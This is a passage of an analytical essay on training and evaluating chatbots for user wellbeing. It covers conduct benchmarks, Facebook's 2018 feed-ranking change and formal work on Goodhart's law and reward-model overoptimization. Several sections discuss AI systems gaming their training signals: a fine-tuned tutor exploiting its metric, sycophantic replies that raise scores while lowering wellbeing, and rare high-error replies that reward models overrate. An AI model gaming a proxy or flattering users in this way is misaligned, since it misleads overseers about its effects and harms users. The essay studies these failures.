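A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported scores of 98.9% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and 96.1% for an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to replace it in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol had more than three times as many bad messages, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. For users under 18, who have stricter rules and a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, while GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors.

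Even as measures of conduct, these tests don't always match what happens in the product. GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm, 90.1% against 96.7%, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The company says it is investigating the mismatch, and it warns against comparing scores across its cards because policies, graders and test cases all change. Comparing companies is harder still, because a high score from Anthropic or Google would mean that its model follows that company's rules. A fair comparison would need to test all the models on the same cases with the same graders.

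Outside researchers have also found better conduct. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o in work from City University of New York and King's College London. It also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies make it less likely that ChatGPT has learned only the quirks of OpenAI's own graders.

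Rules for conduct can cover more than one reply, which helps answer the objection that conduct scores miss harm that builds up slowly, as with the forty evenings of reassurance. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training, with clinicians' advice, on warning signs that emerge over the course of a conversation. Safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. The company also gave ChatGPT short, temporary notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations. So far this work covers only suicide, self-harm and violence, where experts can point to a dangerous reply. Ordinary reassurance is harder to write rules for, because an expert has to decide when it stops being kind. According to Digital Trends, a newer OpenAI benchmark, shaped by more than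 80 licensed experts, includes everyday conversations about relationships and stress.

### From a good reply to a better month

These figures describe only replies and don't show that anyone's life improved, so the link from conduct to wellbeing needs separate evidence.

Users who prefer AIs to people can react differently to the same reply. One rings a friend, another feels lectured and moves to a companion app with no such rule, and a third has nobody to ring and feels worse. The reply gets the same grade in each case, so the provider can't learn from the grade which reaction is most common. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI system's personal advice without becoming any better off, which already gives some reason to doubt that approved replies help users.

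Some rules need this evidence less than others. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model gently tells them that this is impossible. Agreeing would be wrong even if it calmed the user, because the belief is false. The rule about encouraging contact with other people needs the evidence more, because it depends on a prediction that users attached to a chatbot will be less lonely later if it points them towards others. Clinicians' approval is evidence for that prediction, because many of them have watched patients get better or worse over years. But much of that experience comes from patients who made an appointment and came back, and it may not apply to someone who opens an app at two in the morning.

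Judgements of a chatbot's conduct can differ widely from users' reports, as they did for GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 after doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions and families had sued over suicides. Yet The Decoder also reports that Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of killing himself. The lawsuits, his account and the clinicians' ratings can't establish the model's average effect, although the ratings are good evidence that its replies were worse.

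If developers use the same rules to train a chatbot and to monitor it, mistakes in the rules are hard to detect. Suppose the experts overestimate how much warmth encourages dependence. Training makes the model less warm, and its replies score higher with both the automated graders and the clinicians, who come from the same network that helped shape the rules. Meanwhile, lonely users get less comfort. Outside researchers might also miss the problem if they share the experts' belief and they too judge only the replies.

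A provider could check the link between approved conduct and wellbeing by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of the chatbot and asking about their lives some months later. It would have enough people to ask. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. If that share still holds, it amounts to over 1.3 million of the more than 900 million weekly users that Digital Trends reports. Such a study would bring back the delays, missing answers and privacy problems that training on conduct is meant to avoid. But the provider would face them only when validating a rule, or when the chatbot had changed enough to put an old result in doubt. It could still train every day on the rules alone.

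## The case for keeping wellbeing measures as checks

A provider that surveys users only to validate its conduct rules already keeps one wellbeing measure out of training. On a third view, it should keep every wellbeing measure out of training, using the results to check how users are doing but never rewarding the chatbot for improving them. This is because low regret two weeks after a conversation is decent evidence that the conversation did no harm, but only until the provider starts training the chatbot to lower regret.

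Outright defenders of this view are hard to find in the literature on chatbots. Anderson and colleagues support it in part, as they want follow-ups used first for evaluation and only after validation for training. A company can also run a wellbeing test before each launch without holding the view. OpenAI, for example, tests its models for emotional reliance but also trains them on the guides that the test is based on. The closest thing to a direct argument for the view comes from work on tutoring chatbots, which argues that even a validated measure may be unsafe to train on.

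### A tutor that learned its metric

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built a metric of how well an AI tutor adapts to a learner. The tutor reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. The metric scores each of the 25 choices from −1 to +1 and averages the scores. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices. On the 30 cases where the original tutor had done worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the old plans 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03. Their ratings of eight unaltered plans barely changed.

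The metric scores each activity separately against a fixed description of the learner, so the highest-scoring plan repeats the best activity five times. The fine-tuned tutor produced such a plan in every case. A learner who needed practice got five rounds of it, with no adjustment for what she might have learned in the first four. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity".

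I don't think the experiment quite establishes that, because the metric may never have been valid. Even before fine-tuning, the educators' ratings had no detectable relation to the metric, although 90% of them were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation to explain. The fine-tuned tutor also justified its choices in stock phrases that ignored the learner, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a developer who looked only at the metric would have released the worse tutor. The educators' ratings, which nobody had trained on, exposed the problem.

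### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented precedent is Facebook's January 2018 change to its News Feed. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would favor posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the reasoning from the company's internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. The documents show that the change was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and by staff fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

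To work out what "meaningful" meant, the company asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KVIA. It learned that who people interacted with mattered more than how they interacted. It then scored posts with a point system, with multipliers for whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers.

| Interaction | Points |
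|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Under Facebook's scoring system, a post that 100 people liked earned 100 points before multipliers, and one that provoked ten long, furious comments earned 300. Emoji reactions counted for more than likes because, as Nieman Lab (2021) explains, Facebook treated the extra step needed to leave one as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression. Facebook's stated goal was wellbeing, but its target was a measure of usage that awarded the same points regardless of which emotion a post provoked.

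By August 2018 the company's tests showed roughly what it had hoped for: less time spent, a slower decline in comments and, mostly, more daily users. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers later concluded that the weight on reshares amplified angry voices, and that misinformation and toxicity were unusually common in reshared posts. Publishers and political parties had also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative.

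Facebook made its repairs gradually. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and eventually to zero. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for civic and health posts that its algorithm expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

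Several parts of this story are in dispute. Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the Wall Street Journal's series of deliberate mischaracterizations and of ascribing false motives to the company's leaders in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that press coverage focused on anger when all five new reactions carried the same weight. Reason adds that people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so "love" contributed about 25 times as many points. The correction is fair, but political posts can still get angrier when "love" outnumbers "angry" across the whole feed.

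The political effects are even harder to determine. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study in which shares of local Republican parties' posts rose to twice those of local Democratic parties' posts, but the researchers say the cause is difficult to know. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in fall 2017, which alone could explain much of the rise. Most of the evidence concerns posts and feeds, so it can't show whether the change made users' lives better or worse.

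The precedent supports keeping a check outside the target. The summer surveys could contradict the point system because nobody was ranking posts to raise survey answers. But although the warning came within months, the main repairs took years because the company favored the target when it conflicted with the surveys.

Outsiders couldn't apply pressure either, since the surveys were internal. Two years after the surveys, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* still presented the change as an attempt to optimize for wellbeing. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, but argues that metrics are too central to a system to leave out of its description. Secrecy did little to prevent gaming at Facebook, where parties worked out what the algorithm rewarded by watching which of their own posts spread.

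### Why a more capable maximizer can do worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a formal argument against rewarding an imperfect measure. In its model, a designer cares about outcomes but can give an agent only a proxy reward for them. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They compare this agent with one that knows nothing. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superbly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, set somewhere between those two levels, and prove that an agent can stay above V only if its proxy carries enough information about what the designer really wants:

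information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

Here ε is slightly more than the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The other term, p, is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. p matters because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible. If a proxy identifies only a few of them and none is available, the agent pursues whichever available outcome the proxy overrates most.

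With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so a large provider could collect enough to reach this minimum, but that wouldn't make the proxy safe. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more bits. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

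The other main result, "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. Suppose the agent maximizes λ times the proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from the uninformed starting policy. This is the usual training objective with a drift penalty, rescaled so that λ = 1/β, and a small λ means mild optimization. If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others, then for any information budget, however small, some combination of proxy and λ beats the starting level. A proxy that would be disastrous if maximized perfectly can therefore still be useful under restrained optimization. But the result only proves that such a proxy exists. It doesn't show that a feel-better score is one, or when a provider should stop optimizing.

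For chatbots, a reward for outcome reports fits the paper's definition well, because it depends on how things turn out and is surely imperfect. Conduct scores fit less neatly because they grade what the chatbot does, but the paper counts rewards derived from a written constitution among its proxies.

The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is plainly false for chatbots, since a model that has learned that flattery harmed one user can apply the lesson to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large if similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances, but they still treat different clusters as unrelated. They also assume that the reward never changes, whereas providers revise theirs between releases. Finally, an ordinary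 chatbot does not maximize its reward perfectly, because developers stop training early and then freeze the model. The paper leaves open whether such frozen systems are safe.

So the theorem is a reason to worry about very capable systems with fixed rewards, but a poor guide to how much harm training on a wellbeing score would do today. It also applies to approval, which is just as much a proxy as wellbeing scores are. If anything, Goldilocks' Law is an argument against a strict ban on wellbeing rewards, since it leaves room for mild training on them.

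### Whose idea of wellbeing?

Some people would keep wellbeing out of training for a different reason, which is that any wellbeing target builds in contested values. They think users' own preferences are the right default. Anderson and colleagues set out this argument in order to answer it. For example, if someone spends every free hour writing a novel and hardly sees her friends, a chatbot trained on a target that includes friendship might discourage her, while one that follows her preferences would help her write.

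Using a wellbeing measure as a check requires less agreement about values than using it as a target. People who disagree about the value of novels and friendship can still agree that a provider shouldn't release a version of a chatbot that makes its users sleep worse. Choosing what to check is a value judgement, but the provider doesn't have to decide what a life with the highest possible score would look like.

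The argument is weaker as a defense of approval ratings. A thumbs-up records what the novelist liked at that moment, but she may also want to be told that chapter nine is dull. Which of her preferences should count, and over what period, is also contested.

### Twenty candidates and one check

One objection to keeping wellbeing measures as checks is that a check that decides what ships is also a form of selection. Suppose a provider trains twenty candidate versions on approval and surveys users of each one two weeks later. The candidates' true effects on wellbeing are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The survey adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. A candidate passes if it scores above zero, so about ten pass, and the provider ships one of them at random.

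| Rule | Expected survey score | Real gain | Error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship any candidate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship any that passes | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Ship the top scorer | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.05 |

A pass mark selects for error and real wellbeing in the same proportion as picking the top scorer does, but less than half as strongly. It is also safer when a few errors are enormous, which is when El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect hard optimization to do harm. If one candidate scores ten because it drives unhappy users away before the survey reaches them, a provider that ships the top scorer will almost certainly ship it, while a provider that uses a pass mark will ship it about one time in ten.

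This advantage shrinks with repeated releases. Suppose each new batch descends from the last version shipped, varies as much as the first batch did, and has a pass mark set at its own average. Errors due to chance don't accumulate, because the next survey reaches different users, but later versions can inherit a habit of driving unhappy users away. If all the error is inherited in this way, ten releases produce 5.6 points of real improvement and another 5.6 points of false improvement. The chance of passing ten filters that each reject half the candidates is one in 1,024, so by then the provider has selected about as hard as if it had picked the best of a thousand models in a single round.

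Learning which of twenty candidates shipped reveals at most 4.3 bits of information about the survey. Engineers can weaken the check much faster if they read the answers, work out why seven candidates failed and rewrite the training data, because this passes on far more information. A check can also be too similar to the training process from the start. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), one language model wrote the training conversations for a support chatbot and was also the main judge of its replies. The chatbot did well on those metrics, but caregivers rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical.

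A survey that decides launches is not strictly a held-out measure, so a provider that wants one needs a second measure, used only to check whether the survey still works and never to choose between models. If the launch survey keeps improving while the second measure stays flat, the provider should replace the survey. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining several metrics with qualitative accounts. Facebook received a good account in fall 2018, when Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed the company that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he explained how the harm came about, which a survey average couldn't have shown.

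### What the chatbot learns instead

If wellbeing measures were used only as checks, the chatbot would still learn from approval, just as it does while a provider waits for a perfect measure. This is the harder problem with that approach. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that product safeguards will keep conflicting with a model whose training rewards approval.

A check may recover only a little of the lost wellbeing, as the same twenty candidates show. Suppose approval training has left them, on average, two points worse for users than the model they started from. Shipping any candidate with an above-average survey score recovers 0.56 points on average, leaving users 1.44 points worse off. The provider could instead require a score at least equal to the old model's true level. Only one or two of the twenty would pass, and because half of their apparent advantage over the average candidate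 is error, a passing candidate would still be about 0.7 points worse than the old model on average. In roughly one batch in five, none would pass, and the provider would have to keep the old model or lower the bar.

Someone who wants to keep outcome reports out of training can accept all this and change the training target, for example by training on conduct rules and giving approval less weight. The candidate models' wellbeing outcomes would then probably start closer to the old model's, or better, leaving less damage for the survey to detect.

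## How much does measurement error cost? Regressional failure

When a provider ships the best of twenty candidates on a survey where half the variance in scores is noise, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. That fraction depends on the survey's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the goal. Reliability ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure.

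### What selecting on a noisy score gains

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where the score M is the goal G plus independent normal noise, the ratio that Gao and colleagues calculated is the reliability. It is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of G from M, which equals their covariance, here simply Var(G), divided by the variance of M. With normal distributions, whatever the line fails to predict is independent of M, so if the noise averages zero, the line gives the exact expectation:

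expected goal at score m = mean + reliability × (m − mean)

Suppose a chatbot drafts sixteen replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score (best-of-16). The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. At a reliability of 0.5, the score's error has the same variance as the drafts' true effect on the user, so the score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, times that of the true effect. The winning score is therefore, on average, 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 true-effect standard deviations above the mean, and the true gain is half of that, 1.25.

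| Reliability | Average winning score | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |

The least reliable score shows the largest gain on the dashboard. Users lose less than this exaggeration might suggest, because the true gain is proportional to the square root of reliability. If half of the score's variance is noise, users still get 71% of the gain that a perfect score would give. With sixteen drafts per reply, about 6% of the chosen replies would be worse than an average draft. The provider could make up the lost gain by generating about a hundred drafts instead of sixteen, although that roughly doubles the upper bound on KL divergence, from 1.8 to 3.6 nats.

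Under these assumptions, more selection never lowers the expected goal, but it makes the score worse at ranking the remaining candidates. At a reliability of 0.5, the score's correlation with the goal is 0.71 over all candidates and about 0.30 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law because the correlation falls extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls it benign because the goal keeps rising.

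### Errors that more ratings can't remove

Averaging ratings reduces error if users' errors are independent. If a single thumbs-up has a reliability of 0.1, the average of nine ratings of the same reply has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of 36 has a reliability of 0.8. A reward model averages in a similar way across replies, because it learns from many users' judgements of similar messages.

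*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests how much such noise matters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true goal and labels up to 300,000 pairs of replies. Smaller models learn from those labels, then pick the best of up to 8,192 replies. One version of the experiment adds random errors that change 33.6% of the labels. The achievable gain still grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labeled pairs, as it does with clean labels, although the fit is a little looser. At that rate, the simplest version of the formula predicts only about 40% more gain from 500 times as much data.

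The experiment draws each label's error independently, so it can't show what happens when raters make the same mistake. Suppose everyone overrates confident advice, and this shared error has a quarter of the goal's variance. Reliability can then never exceed 0.8, however many people the provider asks. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal shared errors either, so the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is evidence only about their individual errors.

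The reward model also adds errors. If it has learned to overrate replies that open with sympathy, it will do so every time, and scoring the reply again won't correct the error. Gao and colleagues separate the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people want, and their experiments include only the first. In their formula, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model several times during optimization reduces the losses from unfamiliar behavior but leaves the regressional loss unchanged.

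In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) similarly distinguish estimation error, which comes from finite data, from misspecification, which would remain even if training satisfied the stated objective perfectly. They argue that developers need to limit optimization because nobody can locate in advance the point where it turns harmful. No such point exists when the error is independent and normally distributed. Their argument is persuasive when a provider doesn't know what kind of error it has. This is usually the case with wellbeing, because the provider can't observe the goal.

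### When huge errors are common enough to matter

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the usual KL penalty protects the goal from reward errors, both when they are heavy-tailed and when they aren't.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the true value of the replies rises without limit as the provider relaxes the penalty for departing from the original model, provided that better replies always exist. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some chatbots earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and helping users no more than it did. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", though they mean that optimization achieves nothing,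 not that it harms users.

It works because the chatbot needs to exploit a huge error only rarely. Suppose one reply in a million from the original model contains a phrase that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000 points. Training raises the frequency of such replies to one in a thousand and leaves the rest as they were. The average reward goes up by about 10 points, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats, roughly a hundredth of the upper bound for best-of-4.

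Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for such errors. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. Producing the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of responses would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

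This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues could observe only the rewards, not the errors, and a search covers a tiny part of the possible texts. A provider's own reward model for wellbeing could also behave differently. Ratings from one to five can't produce a score of 10,000 by themselves, but minutes of use or the number of comments on a post can reach extreme values, and a reward model's output usually has no upper limit.

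El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar conclusion without reference to any training method. They examine how the goal changes as a selector keeps a smaller share of top scorers. With a goal between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error, the goal rises and then levels off, which is their weak regime. With a power-law error, the goal rises and then falls back to its level without selection. In this strong regime, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

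This reversal happens even though the error is still independent of the goal, because under a power law, the larger an error has to be for a candidate to pass, the further it is likely to exceed that size. If the pass mark is 3 and the error follows a power law with exponent 4, a candidate with a goal value of 1 that passes will score 4 on average, but one with a goal value of 0 that passes will score 4.5. The worse candidate needed a bigger error to pass, so a provider that takes the highest scorer tends to pick it.

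For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how strictly to select. If the score's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive, and at 0.99 the limit is about 14%. By the same rule, best-of-16, which keeps the top 6%, would need a correlation of 0.998, far higher than any wellbeing questionnaire achieves. But the rule assumes a power-law error and a goal with a ceiling. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a goal that also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, selection became harmful only at about one in four million. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the score remains an excellent guide.

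### Flattery breaks the independence assumption

The normal model, the reassuring theorem about KL and most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the error in a score is independent of the goal. Sycophancy violates this assumption. In the quarrel between the sisters, one reply scored a five partly because it took the user's side, which would also make reconciliation less likely. Siding with the user therefore raised the error and lowered the goal's value.

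A small model shows what this can do. Let replies differ in the quality of their advice, Q, and in how much they flatter, F. The two are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. Flattery harms the user but pleases the rater:

goal = Q − F
score = Q + sF

The covariance of goal and score is 1 − s, and the variance of the score is 1 + s². If raters like flattery only moderately, with s = 0.5, each extra point of score comes with 0.4 points more wellbeing. If s = 2, each extra point comes with 0.2 points less wellbeing. Best-of-16 then selects replies that score 3.9 points above average and leave users 0.8 points worse off than the average reply. The model has no heavy tails and no random rating error, so averaging more ratings would not help.

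*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives the general slope for normal variables, (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. It assumes that the goal varies more than the error, in which case selecting for higher scores can't lower the goal on average. This assumption may hold among very different chatbots, but it is less likely to hold among sixteen drafts from one chatbot, which might all contain equally sensible advice and differ mainly in how warmly they agree with the user.

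Error that depends on the goal can also do damage when the score looks fair. Kwa and colleagues imagine an error that averages zero for every candidate, but is large for ordinary candidates and absent for very good and very bad ones. As the pass mark rises, nearly everything that passes is an ordinary candidate whose score was raised by error, so the quality of what passes stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal but a thicker tail where the goal is lower. Strong enough selection then drives the goal down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example where large errors go with low values of the goal and a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster, so the tail alone is a poor guide to the danger when error depends on the goal.

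El-Mhamdi and Hoang's most relevant example for chatbots is a toy recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown before. The designers' test correctly accounts for what the user really likes but underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8, yet the candidate with the highest test score achieves less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best candidate does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as evidence about deployed systems, but a chatbot that users return to every evening has the same kind of feedback loop.

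Kwa and colleagues' best guess is that dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under strong optimization, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to replies unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Both explanations could be right, because a reward model's errors may become correlated with bad replies only once training has led the chatbot to produce replies unlike that data.

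### One conversation in an ordinary month

Wellbeing questionnaires look reliable by the usual standards. The 1985 paper that introduced the Satisfaction with Life Scale reported a correlation of 0.82 between people's answers two months apart. In its developers' studies, the PERMA Profiler had an internal consistency above 0.9 for the overall score, though nearer 0.7 for the engagement items. Internal consistency measures how well the answers agree at a single sitting, so if a bad mood lowers all of them, that counts as agreement.

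These figures describe how well a questionnaire distinguishes between people, but a provider needs to distinguish between chatbots. Someone with a happy marriage and a secure job may score far above someone with neither, and no conversation will close much of that gap. If the standard deviation between people is 1, a retest correlation of 0.82 means that the change in a person's answer over two months has a standard deviation of about 0.6. A version of a chatbot that raises life satisfaction by 0.05 on that scale has an effect one twelfth the size of that standard deviation.

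Suppose the true effects of candidate versions differ with a standard deviation of 0.05. One user's answer then measures a version's effect with a reliability of 0.0025. The average of 400 answers has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of 1,600 has a reliability of 0.8. If a provider tests sixteen versions on 400 users each, the winner will appear to be about 0.12 above average but will really be about 0.06 above. That gain is worth collecting 6,400 answers, although the provider couldn't be confident that any particular version beat another.

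Confidence requires more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two versions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the provider needs this many answers per version:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

If it also surveys everyone beforehand and compares the changes, about 2,300 users per version are enough, given the retest correlation above. Either number is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A sample that size can validate a release, but training on individual replies would need far more answers, since one reply presumably has a smaller effect than a whole version.

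Missing answers are a more serious problem when they depend on how users are doing. If 30% of users respond regardless of how they are, the provider sends out 21,000 invitations per version and loses only time. But suppose half the users of each version have a good month and would answer 6, while the other half have a bad month and would answer 4. With version A, 40% of both groups respond, and the average is 5. With version B, only 30% of the unhappy group respond, so the average rises to 5.14. The standard deviation is 1, so B seems better by nearly three times the effect the provider was looking for, and a larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain. A larger sample also won't correct for shifts in the answers that occur because users have started to use the scale differently.

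Controlled studies have this difficulty too. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials of chatbot use lasting three to twelve weeks, and names dropout and volunteer bias as limitations. When surveys are missing, a language model could estimate a person's score from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues think this is worth developing, but warn that without proper validation such estimates are only "weak context-specific approximations". The errors would also be learned, so a model that reads cheerful messages as a sign of a good life would make that mistake about every user who writes cheerfully.

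Averages are least informative about rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, so a sample of 6,300 would include about nine such people. If one user in 10,000 has a crisis in a given month and a new version doubles that rate, detecting the increase with the same confidence would take about 235,000 users per version. Even if each additional crisis lowered that person's life satisfaction by two standard deviations, the average would drop by only 0.0002 standard deviations.

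Such cases also make a bounded scale less reassuring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, in a passage they call speculative, that a measure can have no long tail while the goal has a long negative one. The error, measure minus goal, then has a long positive tail. On a five-point scale, for example, users can answer no lower than one, whether they have had a dull week or have lost their job and their marriage.

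## Does the proxy hold at extremes of chatbot behavior? Extremal failure

A measure can be almost free of noise and still mislead a provider once training takes the chatbot beyond the behavior on which anyone checked the measure. An invented model of reassurance shows how. Let a be the amount of reassurance that a chatbot gives, and let the user's wellbeing be

G = 2a − a²

A little reassurance calms people enough to think, but a lot lets them avoid thinking. The provider doesn't know this formula. Its past chatbots gave between 0 and 0.5 units of reassurance, spread evenly over that range, so it fits a straight line to the results and uses the line as its proxy. The line has a slope of 1.5, and its error within that range is at most about 0.04.

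| Reassurance (a) | Line's prediction | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 0 |

Wellbeing peaks at a = 1, but a chatbot that maximizes the prediction keeps adding reassurance past that point. At a = 2, the line predicts wellbeing of about 3, but users are no better off than with no reassurance.

### A bend or a break

In principle, the provider could have found the problem in its own data, because the curve already bends slightly between 0 and 0.5. The relation it assumed was too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. But the bend is hard to detect. Suppose users' wellbeing also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the upward slope, the provider needs about 170 answers. To have the same chance of detecting the bend, it needs about 22,600.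 If its chatbots had covered the range from 0 to 1, it would need only about 1,400, since the required number is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the range. A provider worried about a bend therefore learns much more from testing a few unusually reassuring chatbots on consenting users than from surveying more users of its ordinary ones.

A change of regime leaves no such trace in the data from below the point where it happens. Suppose the formula holds up to a = 0.8, but beyond that the user stops ringing her sister because the chatbot has already calmed her down, and her wellbeing drops by 1. A provider that had estimated the bend perfectly from data below 0.8 would aim for a = 1, leaving her wellbeing at 0. Stopping just short of 0.8 would have left it at about 0.96.

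*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that it is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change in behavior. This describes the break well but not the bend, which can cancel the whole benefit without any sharp change.

### The rise and fall of the true score

To trace such a curve in language models, Gao and colleagues needed a goal they could measure at every level of optimization. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a chatbot against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

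They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot. The gold score starts at zero and follows a different formula for each method. In both formulas, α sets how steeply the score climbs at first and β sets how quickly the gains erode. The formulas also determine where the score peaks and where it falls back to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
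|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to zero | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| KL at zero, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

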